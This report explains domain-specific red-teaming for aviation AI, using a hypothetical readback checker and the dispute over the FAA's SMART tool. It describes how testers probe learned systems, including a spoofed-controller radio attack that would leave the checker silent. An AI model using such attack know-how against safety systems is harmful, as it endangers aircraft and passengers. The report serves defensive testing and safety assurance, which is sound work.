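# Domain-specific red-teaming for aviation and other safety-critical AI systems

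## What red-teaming is and what aviation safety already requires

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, using people or programs, to learn how it can fail. Domain-specific red-teaming is done by people qualified in the work the system will do. In aviation, these are pilots, air traffic controllers and safety engineers, who work with specialists in AI and computer security. The practice is still young in AI, but aviation has long had its own ways of looking for failures. An aircraft manufacturer must list the ways each system can fail, rank those failures by their effects and show that the worst are extremely rare. A red team for an aviation AI system works within this framework and uses much of its vocabulary.

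### Red-teaming and its neighbours

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units and trained officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

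AI red-teaming has no settled definition. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems and treats it as part of ordinary software testing. Majumdar and colleagues want a broader process that starts before anything is built, includes legal and management staff, and examines what the organisation did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions. They criticise most AI red teams for testing only the model and ignoring the system around it. This criticism seems right for aviation, where the radio, the display and the controller's workload all affect whether a wrong output does harm. Requiring third parties also has some merit, because outsiders have less reason to go easy on a product.

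Other kinds of testing overlap with red-teaming but yield different evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. It produces a rate, such as 97 percent correct, that a buyer can use to compare two systems. However, it covers only the cases its makers thought of, and the rate applies only to a similar mix of cases. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. If it succeeds, it proves that the system can be breached, but it provides little evidence about failures that involve no attacker, such as speech-recognition software confusing two aircraft with similar call signs.

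Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Where it works, it is the strongest evidence available because it covers cases nobody tried. But someone must first define the property exactly, and "the pilot's words mean the same as the controller's" is hard to express mathematically. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any single method that could decide whether every program has a given non-trivial property. They summarise it as the impossibility of proving non-trivial properties of programs in general, but engineers do prove properties of particular programs.

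Red-teaming produces examples of failures. One well-documented example proves that a failure is possible and often shows how it happens, which a percentage rarely does. These examples don't establish how often failures occur, because red-teamers search for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. If they find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the system has no failures.

### Hazards, severity and probability

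A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. For example, two aircraft cleared to the same level on crossing routes are a hazard because they may collide if both are on time, even though nothing happens if one is late. Safety engineers rank each failure by its worst credible effect. This rank, called the severity class, determines how rare the failure must be.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the classes and numbers for large airplanes. The binding rule uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and the circular attaches figures to them as guidance. It describes one acceptable way to comply, but others are allowed.

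| Severity class | Effect | Allowed likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour, to the order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
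| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

Failures with no safety effect carry no probability requirement, and for minor ones the manufacturer need not do the calculation. The figures are averages. Engineers divide the number of times they expect a failure condition to occur over the whole life of every airplane of a type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. For example, a thousand airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulate 90 million hours. At the maximum allowed rate, a major failure condition would occur about 900 times, or a little less than once per airplane, and a hazardous one would occur nine times in the whole fleet. The expected number for a catastrophic one is 0.09, so it would most likely never occur.

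The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all the aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. Because the 100 is a round assumption, the result is better read as an order of magnitude than a measured threshold.

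Meeting the FAA's numerical guidelines provides, in the agency's words, "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and tells designers to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. It pays special attention to latent failures, which nobody detects and no indicator shows when they occur. For example, a warning system that has stopped working can look the same as a working one that has detected no problem.

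Two limits of this scheme matter to a red team. It counts gusts, lightning and bird strikes as external events but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, which separate security standards cover. The FAA also does not consider it feasible at present to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. When safety depends on a pilot noticing a fault and responding, the manufacturer must instead consult pilots, engineers, human-factors specialists and others as appropriate about whether the pilot would do so, and may have to confirm their judgement in a simulator.

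These requirements apply to equipment aboard the airplane. Software for air traffic control on the ground has its own standards and levels of rigour, so the figures in the table do not transfer directly to a controller's tool. In both cases, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer that failure has to be.

### Design assurance and the operational design domain

Engineers can measure the rate at which a part such as a relay wears out, but a design mistake has no failure rate. A wrong line of code is present from the first day and does damage whenever the right conditions occur. The FAA defines the two problems separately and addresses design mistakes through development assurance, also called design assurance. This is the planned, systematic work by which a developer shows, to an adequate level of confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

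Exhaustive testing may be enough for a simple device. A complex or highly integrated system has too many possible states to test exhaustively, so the developer controls the development process as well as testing the product. The developer links each requirement to a piece of design, then to code, then to a test, and an inspector can follow these links in either direction. The rigour of this work depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. By convention, airborne software whose failure would be catastrophic gets level A, hazardous level B, major level C and minor level D, with level E for software that has no effect on safety.

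Assurance also requires stating the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. These conditions, called the operational design domain, cover airspace, weather, traffic, equipment and users. Airplanes have long had something similar in the flight manual's operating envelope. A component trained on data needs a more detailed description because it may depend on things no flight manual covers, such as the angle of the sun on a camera or a speaker's accent.

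Developers of self-driving cars usually build the operational design domain out of scenarios, for instance a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vehicles. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) instead proposes explicitly setting out the parameters that define the domain, then sorting the kinds of data the product can meet in operation, along with their consequences for the whole system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for AI developers, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system's operation into a domain for the learned component inside it. If developers get this step wrong, the component is trained for a narrower range of conditions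 than it will eventually meet in ordinary operation.

### Why a learned system fits badly

A conventional altitude alert might be required to sound a tone when the aircraft strays 300 feet from its assigned altitude. An inspector can find the line of code that compares the two altitudes, but a neural network that has learned from recordings to recognise spoken altitudes has no such line. Training has adjusted a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs were mostly right, and no particular weight corresponds to any particular requirement.

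Industry identified this problem some years ago. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft guidelines for machine learning, describes conventional software as designed by humans for humans, with source code traceable to functional requirements. In a learned model, the machine develops the low-level design, and nobody can trace it directly to functional needs. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also concedes that system-level requirements passed down to a learned model may not fully describe its behaviour.

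The proposed remedy shifts scrutiny from code to data. EASA's 2024 concept paper calls this learning assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. The component must also generalise to operational data it has never seen, performing adequately on it, and remain robust across foreseeable conditions. That is harder to demonstrate than a link from a requirement to a line of code, because it depends on whether the data represent the world well enough. For airborne systems, both the EASA paper and the 2025 draft standard apply only up to level C, which broadly excludes learned components from functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning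 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

Spring and Bawa think that people exaggerate the difference between AI and conventional software. They argue that conventional software is unpredictable too, and can be deadly. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that caused several deaths in 1986 because of a flaw in the order in which its software executed operations, a kind of fault that is hard to reproduce. They conclude that established methods of software testing need some adaptation for AI but no drastic change. Their argument is persuasive about testing, but aviation also relies on traceability, precisely because it long ago gave up on testing complex software exhaustively. Machine learning removes that traceability, so developers have to rely more on finding failures directly, which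 is the practical case for red-teaming.

### Where AI stands in aviation in late 2026

How much harm a wrong output can do depends largely on who acts on it, and EASA classifies AI accordingly. At Level 1 the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions itself while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and either a person monitors it remotely or nobody is involved.

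Traffic planning is the most visible use, and a wrong output there can affect an aircraft only if a person accepts it. The FAA's SMART tool suggests routes and schedules to traffic managers, and the agency's head told Congress in December that the tool runs separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use a similar product for their flight dispatchers.

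Tools that advise controllers affect aircraft more directly. EASA gives the example of conflict detection and resolution software, which predicts when two aircraft will come too close and proposes a way to avoid it. As long as the tool only advises, the controller still has to speak to the pilot, so two people can catch a wrong proposal. But if the tool fails to issue an alert, neither of them has anything to check.

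EASA's example for flight crews is visual landing guidance, in which a computer interprets camera images of the runway. With a Level 1 aid, the output affects the aircraft only if the pilot acts on it. A Level 2 system could move the aircraft in response to a wrong output, and the pilot would then have to notice and take over.

Experimental aircraft have gone further. CNN's 2026 report *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a journalist's flight over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan controlled by Merlin Pilot, a system from the start-up Merlin Labs. A language-processing model processed speech from a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot had to say "Authorize" before the airplane turned to its new course. On final approach, the system operated the controls through a slight crosswind until touchdown, without a person approving each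 movement. A wrong output then would have reached the aircraft at once and left the test pilot to correct it. Merlin reports hundreds of test flights and is seeking FAA certification. Its chief executive says the aim is to put AI alongside human pilots, and the company regards pilotless passenger flights as still far away.

Office and maintenance uses attract less attention. They include analysing safety data, assessing trainees' performance and detecting damage in photographs of aircraft. These tools don't control the aircraft, but if the software misses a crack and no inspector looks at the same photograph, the aircraft can return to service with the damage. EASA also distinguishes tools by whether their output is checked. A tool needs its own qualification if safety-related work relies on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the output.

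The rest of this report uses a hypothetical "readback checker" as its worked example. This software listens to air traffic radio, compares each pilot's repetition of an instruction (the readback) with what the controller said, and warns the controller when the two differ. It only advises the controller and cannot instruct pilots or move aircraft. A false warning takes a few seconds of the controller's time, but a missed error can leave a pilot following an instruction that nobody gave.

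## Deciding what to test

A red team has limited time, and even a tool as simple as the readback checker will meet an endless variety of voices, instructions and radio noise. The team therefore decides what to test before it starts, in six steps:

1. Draw the boundary of the system.
2. State what the system is for and the conditions in which it should work.
3. List the hazards.
4. Trace each hazard back to something the AI could do or fail to do.
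5. Rank these behaviours by severity and by exposure, which is how often circumstances arise in which the behaviour could do harm.
6. Write test objectives and a rule for stopping.

### Boundary, function and operating conditions

The test boundary for the readback checker has to include the speech-recognition model, the comparison software, the display, the controller and the procedures the controller follows after a warning. A team that tested only the speech-recognition model would count correctly recognised words, but the model could recognise every word and the controller could still miss the warning because another window covers it. The airline's cockpit equipment can stay outside the boundary, as long as the team writes down its assumptions about that equipment.

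The intended function needs equally careful wording. "Detect readback errors" would let a warning count as a success even if it came a minute late. A better version is "warn the controller, in time to correct the pilot, when a readback differs in meaning from the instruction".

The operational design domain takes more work to write. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center and their co-authors write one for PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the advisory tables of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers.

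The researchers list operating conditions in a table, where each row gives a condition's permitted values and a label, "include" or "exclude". The table for PYCASX includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 5,000 feet per minute and traffic no denser than 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. It excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures. The crew must not use the system in an excluded condition. The researchers assume that any condition missing from the table makes no difference, and someone has to check that assumption later.

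The learned component has its own table. EASA reserves the term "operational design domain" for this component-level description and calls the system-level one the "operational domain". For the network that advises climbs and descents, the table replaces the aircraft's own altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, up to 10,000 feet. Two aircraft would close that gap in a minute if each moved vertically towards the other at 5,000 feet per minute. The table has 16 attributes. The MLEAP consortium's earlier description of the network for turns had only six and omitted the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could have entered a training set intended for airplanes.

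Two settings in the PYCASX table would interest a red team: the pilot's reaction time, set at zero seconds following earlier research, and GPS error, also set at zero. No pilot reacts instantly, so an advisory that is safe only with an instant response could come too late in a real cockpit.

The same format suits the readback checker. These rows are invented:

| Group | Label | Condition | Value |
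|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Include | Airspace | En-route sectors above 19,500 feet |
| Environment | Include | Radio | One VHF voice frequency |
| Environment | Exclude | Radio | Two people transmitting at once |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Language | English |
| Dynamic elements | Exclude | Language | Any other |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Traffic | Up to 120 readbacks an hour |

Within the included ranges, the team looks for wrong or missing warnings. For cases where two people transmit at once, it tests whether the display shows the controller that the checker has stopped working. It also looks for conditions missing from the table, such as an oxygen mask muffling a pilot's voice.

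### Two ways of listing hazards

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen if each function of a system stopped, stopped without anyone noticing, or gave a wrong result, and they assign each outcome a severity class. If the readback checker fails and displays a fault message, the controller goes back to listening unaided, but if it fails silently, the controller may keep relying on it.

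*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* describes a safety assessment of software closely related to the readback checker. The software recognises call signs and commands and shows them to the controller. The assessors analysed four use cases and identified eight functional hazards. They set design requirements for normal, abnormal and degraded operation, which matters because speech software may behave quite differently when a radio or data feed is failing.

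System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with control instead of functions. It grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her main insight: in complex systems that depend on software, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what issues each command and what feedback comes back. For each command, or "control action", they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

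- It does not happen when the situation requires it.
- It happens when it should not, or in the wrong form.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and call these explanations loss scenarios. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that the environment and the state of the system can lead to an unsafe action even when every component in the control loop operates properly.

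The two methods work well together. A functional hazard assessment gives the severity class that aviation rules call for, which STPA does not supply. STPA requires analysts to consider timing and duration for every action, whereas in a functional assessment, whether analysts do so depends more on the individual. Experts from EASA, NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and Brazil's aviation authority joined the FAA in evaluating STPA for uses that include certification.

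STPA's main drawback is the amount of work it takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The analysis also has to be repeated when the design changes. In an example from *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), designers add an automated warning because pilots may judge distance unreliably. The warning is a new control action that can itself go wrong, and so is the readback checker.

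### What hazard analyses have found in AI and automated systems

The most detailed recent results come from medicine. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) examines a highly automated radiotherapy system at Massachusetts General Hospital that makes a new treatment plan from a scan taken at each session. The team found 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. They judged that the hospital's existing quality checks would detect 257 of these, might detect 144 and were unlikely to detect the remaining 95.

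Many of those 95 arose because someone had not reviewed information. For example, a therapist might forget to enter details of how to position the patient, or not know where to enter them. Across the whole analysis, the most common causes were distraction or accidental omission, rushing, and poor training. A test of the planning software alone would reveal none of these. The figure of 95 is the team's estimate of what the checks would miss, and nobody planted errors to check it. The analysis took seven people a year of monthly meetings, plus several hours of work each between meetings.

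*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) examines how doctors use an AI diagnosis and deliberately leaves out failures of the algorithm. It derives 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios from five control actions. An accuracy test would count one of these scenarios as a success, even though the doctor misreads the system's technically correct explanation because it does not fit their understanding of the case.

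They then proposed using disagreement between different methods of explaining the same AI output as a warning sign for such cases. On 40 images of skin lesions, the areas that two methods highlighted as important had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This confirms that explanations can conflict, but no doctors took part, so the experiment did not test whether the conflict leads to wrong diagnoses.

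*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The hazards it identifies are in the software around the model: an unlogged call to the model, two documents silently attributed to different versions of the model, and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. Testing the model's answers one by one would reveal little about these problems.

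Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica (2026), a Brazilian engineering school, applied STPA to pilots' use of voice recognition in the cockpit, including on single-pilot flights. It did this at the concept stage, before any detailed design existed, when changing who confirms a command is far cheaper than it would be in a finished product.

No hazard list is complete, however. Foote and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that used a different method on the same type of radiotherapy system. A year of treating patients showed that some of the listed concerns did not apply and that several real failures had not been listed. A red team should therefore leave some sessions free for experts to follow their own suspicions.

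### The readback checker's hazards

In this invented example, an aircraft is flying level at 28,000 feet. The controller tells the pilot to descend to 24,000 feet after passing RIVER, a point on the route. "After passing RIVER" is an execution condition, the part of an instruction that determines when or where it applies. Other aircraft are crossing at 27,000 feet before RIVER and at 23,000 feet beyond it.

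The loss to prevent is a collision. The main hazard is an aircraft heading for or leaving a level without the controller's knowledge. The checker's control action is its warning, which can be unsafe in each of the four ways.

In one possible failure, the pilot reads back 22,000 feet instead of 24,000, and the checker gives no warning. Static may have hidden a syllable, or the software may have transcribed the expected altitude instead of the one the pilot said. The aircraft then descends through the traffic at 23,000 feet.

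The checker can warn about a correct readback, for example when the pilot repeats the instruction in an unusual order. The controller then asks for a repeat, and the exchange can block the frequency for several seconds while another pilot is trying to call. If this happens often enough, controllers may stop taking warnings seriously.

The pilot omits "after passing RIVER" and starts down at once. At 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft reaches the traffic at 27,000 feet in 30 seconds. The checker detects the omission only after working through a queue of other transmissions, so its warning comes after the aircraft has left its level.

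**The warning clears before anyone has corrected the error.** The checker warns that a pilot has the wrong altitude while the controller is talking to somebody else. The pilot then reads back a new speed correctly. The software treats this as resolving the altitude error and clears the warning, but the pilot still has the wrong altitude.

### Natural conditions, honest error and attack

Each of these failures can have several causes, and the cause determines how to test for it. One cause is rare natural conditions, such as heavy static or a combination of accent, engine noise and a weak signal. Engineers can measure how often such conditions occur, vary them one at a time and, for some systems, have a program search simulated flights for dangerous combinations. With the readback checker, the team could gradually add static to recorded readbacks until the warnings fail, then check how often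 real radio traffic is that noisy.

Testing for honest human error requires different material. A pilot with a similar call sign may answer an instruction meant for someone else. A controller may say one altitude while intending another, and the pilot may repeat it correctly. The checker will then find no difference between the instruction and the readback and, as designed, give no warning. Adding noise to recordings would not reveal this problem, so controllers and pilots need to write such cases from experience and incident reports, then act them out under a realistic workload.

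Attackers choose the moment when they can do the most damage, so how often something has happened in the past is a poor guide to what they will do next. Ordinary air traffic radio does not authenticate the speaker. Someone with a transmitter could imitate the controller and give a false instruction, which the pilot would read back correctly. If the readback checker takes both voices from the radio, it receives two matching messages and raises no alert. If it takes the controller's words directly from the microphone, it could detect that the pilot read back an instruction the controller never gave.

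The team has to specify what equipment, access and knowledge the attacker has, much as nuclear regulators define the attacker that a plant must withstand. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can help organise this work. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes a security version of the method for systems that can behave dangerously even when nothing in them has broken.

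### Ranking, test objectives and stopping

The team will have more unsafe actions than it has time to test, so it should rank them by severity first, then by exposure. A useful third criterion is how likely existing checks are to catch each action, which Foote and colleagues used to sort theirs. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), funded by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, develops a ranking for electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. If a failure could be catastrophic, low exposure can justify postponing its test but not cancelling it. For attacks, the team needs to judge how feasible they are rather than how often they occur.

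For the readback checker, a missed altitude error ranks highest, because it can lead to a collision and altitude instructions are routine. A late warning comes next, then a warning that clears too soon, which the controller has at least had a chance to see. False warnings rank last but could be frequent. If pilots make 120 readbacks an hour, one in 200 is wrong, and the checker flags 2 percent of the correct ones, it would give about 2.4 false warnings an hour and at most 0.6 true ones. At least about four in five warnings would then be false.

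Next, the team turns each unsafe action into something it can test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives its safety constraints by inverting the hazards, so that each constraint describes a state the system must not enter. Such constraints are a good start but are often too vague to test. For instance, Hagiwara and colleagues invert automation bias into a rule that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, and nobody could say whether a given clinician had passed. A pass criterion also needs a quantity and a limit. The limits in the table below are invented.

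| Unsafe control action | Test objective | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning of a wrong altitude | Find a wrong altitude that the checker accepts | The checker warns of all 200 errors that controllers and pilots have written for the test |
| Warning of a correct readback | Find accents, phrasings and noise that trigger false warnings | No more than one false warning per hour of recorded ordinary traffic |
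| Warning after the aircraft has left its level | Find what delays a warning, such as a burst of transmissions | Every warning appears within 2 seconds of the end of the readback |
| Warning clears before correction | Find events that remove a warning while the error remains | The warning stays until the pilot reads back the correct value or the controller dismisses it |

The 2-second limit for the software assumes that the pilot starts to descend 10 seconds after the readback, and that the controller needs 5 of those seconds to notice the warning and begin speaking, and 3 more to say the correction. If the team had assumed an instant human reaction, as the PYCASX table does, the limit would have been 7 seconds, and the checker could have passed the test even if its warnings came too late. A real team would time controllers at work before setting the limit.

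The team should also write its stopping rule before testing begins, because almost any result will look sufficient once the schedule is tight. For the readback checker, the team might stop when it has tested every high-ranking objective across all the included conditions and three sessions in a row with different experts have produced no new kind of failure. If money runs out first, the team reports which objectives it did not reach. It should also stop early if it finds a failure so basic that the developer will have to redesign the system, since further results would describe the old design.

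### The dispute over scope

Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in red-teaming. A model-level team would test the speech recogniser alone to find out which numbers it confuses. That is necessary, but it would miss the warning that clears too soon, because that fault is in the display software. Majumdar and colleagues accept model testing as one part of red-teaming, but want red-teaming to cover seven stages in a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team asks whether the problem needs AI. Later it considers whether users rely on the system too much, whether false alarms wear them down and whether performance declines as the world changes.

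*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, which it defines by the imitation of real adversaries. It also argues for testing whole systems, because attackers target the weakest point whether or not it involves AI. A review it cites covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. Industry also draws on cyber red-teaming. DNV's *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries*, for example, models AI red-teaming on simulated cyberattacks.

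The disagreement is therefore mainly about what should guide the search. Sinha and colleagues tell teams to weigh each risk by the likelihood that someone will exploit it. But a tired pilot can omit "after passing RIVER" from a readback without anyone exploiting the checker, so a team that followed this advice strictly could rank the most ordinary danger near the bottom. The same paper recommends varying environmental conditions and testing for rare failures, so the team would probably still find the problems with static, but it would be less likely to notice that controllers had stopped believing the warnings.

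Majumdar and colleagues would probably find that problem early. Their weakness is that they ask so many questions and give little guidance on which to drop when time is short. A team could spend weeks on staff incentives and retirement plans without playing the recogniser a single wrong altitude. They call for threat modelling but give less of the detail needed to imitate a particular attacker, such as someone with a transmitter and a copy of the controller's voice.

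For a safety-critical system, the hazard list is a better guide than looking only for attacks or only for accidental failures, because it starts with the possible harms and leaves their causes open. Security specialists can then test scenarios such as someone impersonating a controller on the radio, under rules of engagement that limit the simulated attack. Working controllers and pilots can test for failures such as an omitted condition or a warning that disappears too soon.

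## Choosing the red team and setting its rules

People tend to find the failures their work has taught them to expect, so a red team for an aviation system needs members from several occupations. It also needs written rules, because some of its tests could do harm if they reached live equipment.

### What each member finds

Line controllers and line pilots do the job every day rather than managing or teaching it. A controller testing the readback checker would know that controllers under pressure pack three instructions into one transmission, and that an overloaded pilot may answer with only a call sign. A pilot would know that one person in the cockpit often talks on the radio while the other sets the autopilot. A correct readback therefore doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will level off at the right altitude, and the checker cannot detect a wrong altitude set on the autopilot.

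Instructors and examiners have watched many trainees make mistakes, so they know which ones recur and how to provoke them, for instance by adding traffic until the trainee stops listening closely to readbacks. They are also used to marking against a written standard, whereas a line controller might only say that something felt wrong.

Safety engineers look for safeguards that can fail together. For example, if the checker's warnings and fault messages appear in the same window, a frozen window hides both. Human-factors researchers study how people perceive, decide and work with equipment, and they measure behaviour as well as asking people about it. Controllers may believe they look at every warning even when eye-tracking recordings show that they miss some.

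AI testers know how learned models go wrong. They would ask whether the developer trained the speech recogniser on the recordings it supplied for testing, because a high score would then mean little. Security testers assume that somebody wants the system to fail. They would ask who can alter the checker's software or feed it false audio, which controllers rarely have to consider in their work.

Maintenance and dispatch staff are easy to leave out of the red team. A technician knows that the backup radio sounds different from the main one, and that a headset can deteriorate for months before anyone replaces it. A dispatcher, who plans an airline's flights from the ground, knows which flights with similar call signs will be in the air together after the next schedule change.

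### Examining an AI system like a trainee

Besides suggesting test cases, instructors can examine an AI system that is meant to control air traffic itself as they would a trainee controller, in a simulator with set exercises and the same marking standards. Project Bluebird, a British research project on AI agents for air traffic control, has taken this approach. An examiner might notice that an agent kept every aircraft apart but left no room for a late change of plan, a problem that wouldn't show up in a count of conflicts.

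An examination designed for people relies on abilities that people share, so when a trainee handles ten varied exercises well, the examiner can reasonably expect the eleventh to go well too. A learned agent, however, might pass all ten and then fail because someone renamed a point on the route. Testers should therefore change small details in the exercises the agent passed and run them again.

### What experts miss

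Experts from the same workplace share habits. Controllers at one centre may all shorten an instruction in the same way, so none of them thinks to test how the checker handles the full version. Two controllers from different centres are more useful for finding such gaps than four from the same centre.

Most aviation experts also have little practice at attacking models. A controller might try a dozen wrong readbacks, see a dozen warnings and conclude that the software works. An AI tester would vary the speed, pitch and static of one recorded readback hundreds of times, but might report a failure on a sentence that no pilot would say. The two work better as a pair, with the controller judging which variations are realistic.

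Bias from loyalty is harder to correct. Employees of the operator may want the project to succeed, or may fear for their jobs if they obstruct it. Outsiders have interests too. A consultant may hope for more work, and a researcher may gain early access to a valuable system. The team can record these interests and make sure no group with the same stake has a majority.

### The dispute over SMART

The argument over SMART, the FAA's AI tool for planning air traffic, is largely about who took part in testing it. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules and airport capacity, to predict where congestion will develop and suggest plans. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that leaves controllers responsible for separation (keeping aircraft safely apart).

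In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. Limited use of its AI tool began on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in "design, testing, or implementation" and so could not judge the effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The main airline trade association welcomed the tool.

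On 9 October, 25 Democratic members of Congress asked the FAA to pause its use of SMART, an AI-based air traffic control system. They complained that controllers and their union had no part in design, testing or training (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*). They also wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and asked for an answer by 19 October (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). They wanted to know how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, what standard it had to meet before it expanded, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident (AVweb, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*).

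Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments and performance measures. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the lawmakers also questioned the decision to start in such congested airspace.

In the government's public response, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI", as Shepardson reports, and said controllers would always control the airspace. The head of Air Space Intelligence told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision, and that much of the scepticism came from people not knowing how the software works.

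On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle traffic between airports. Three days later, the agency stopped flights across the country for more than four hours because of a failure that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later traced to work on a telecommunications network, not to SMART. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats objected to the expansion of a "largely untested system", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They wrote that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated it properly. They also cited unproven reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment to the press and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

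Bedford, the only listed witness at a House hearing on 1 December, said that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines and had expanded the tool because aviation companies and others wanted to try it on more routes. He also said that a safety officer was working within the project. When Representative Hank Johnson asked what benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none, MeriTalk reports. SMART's uses are growing. In *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026), the administrator describes using a new component of the platform to follow a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket.

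The FAA's strongest point is that SMART's suggestions must pass through people before they can affect any aircraft. The critics point to missing evidence, not to a recommendation known to be dangerous. Party politics may also have made the dispute more heated, since the signatories are Democrats and the programme belongs to a Republican administration.

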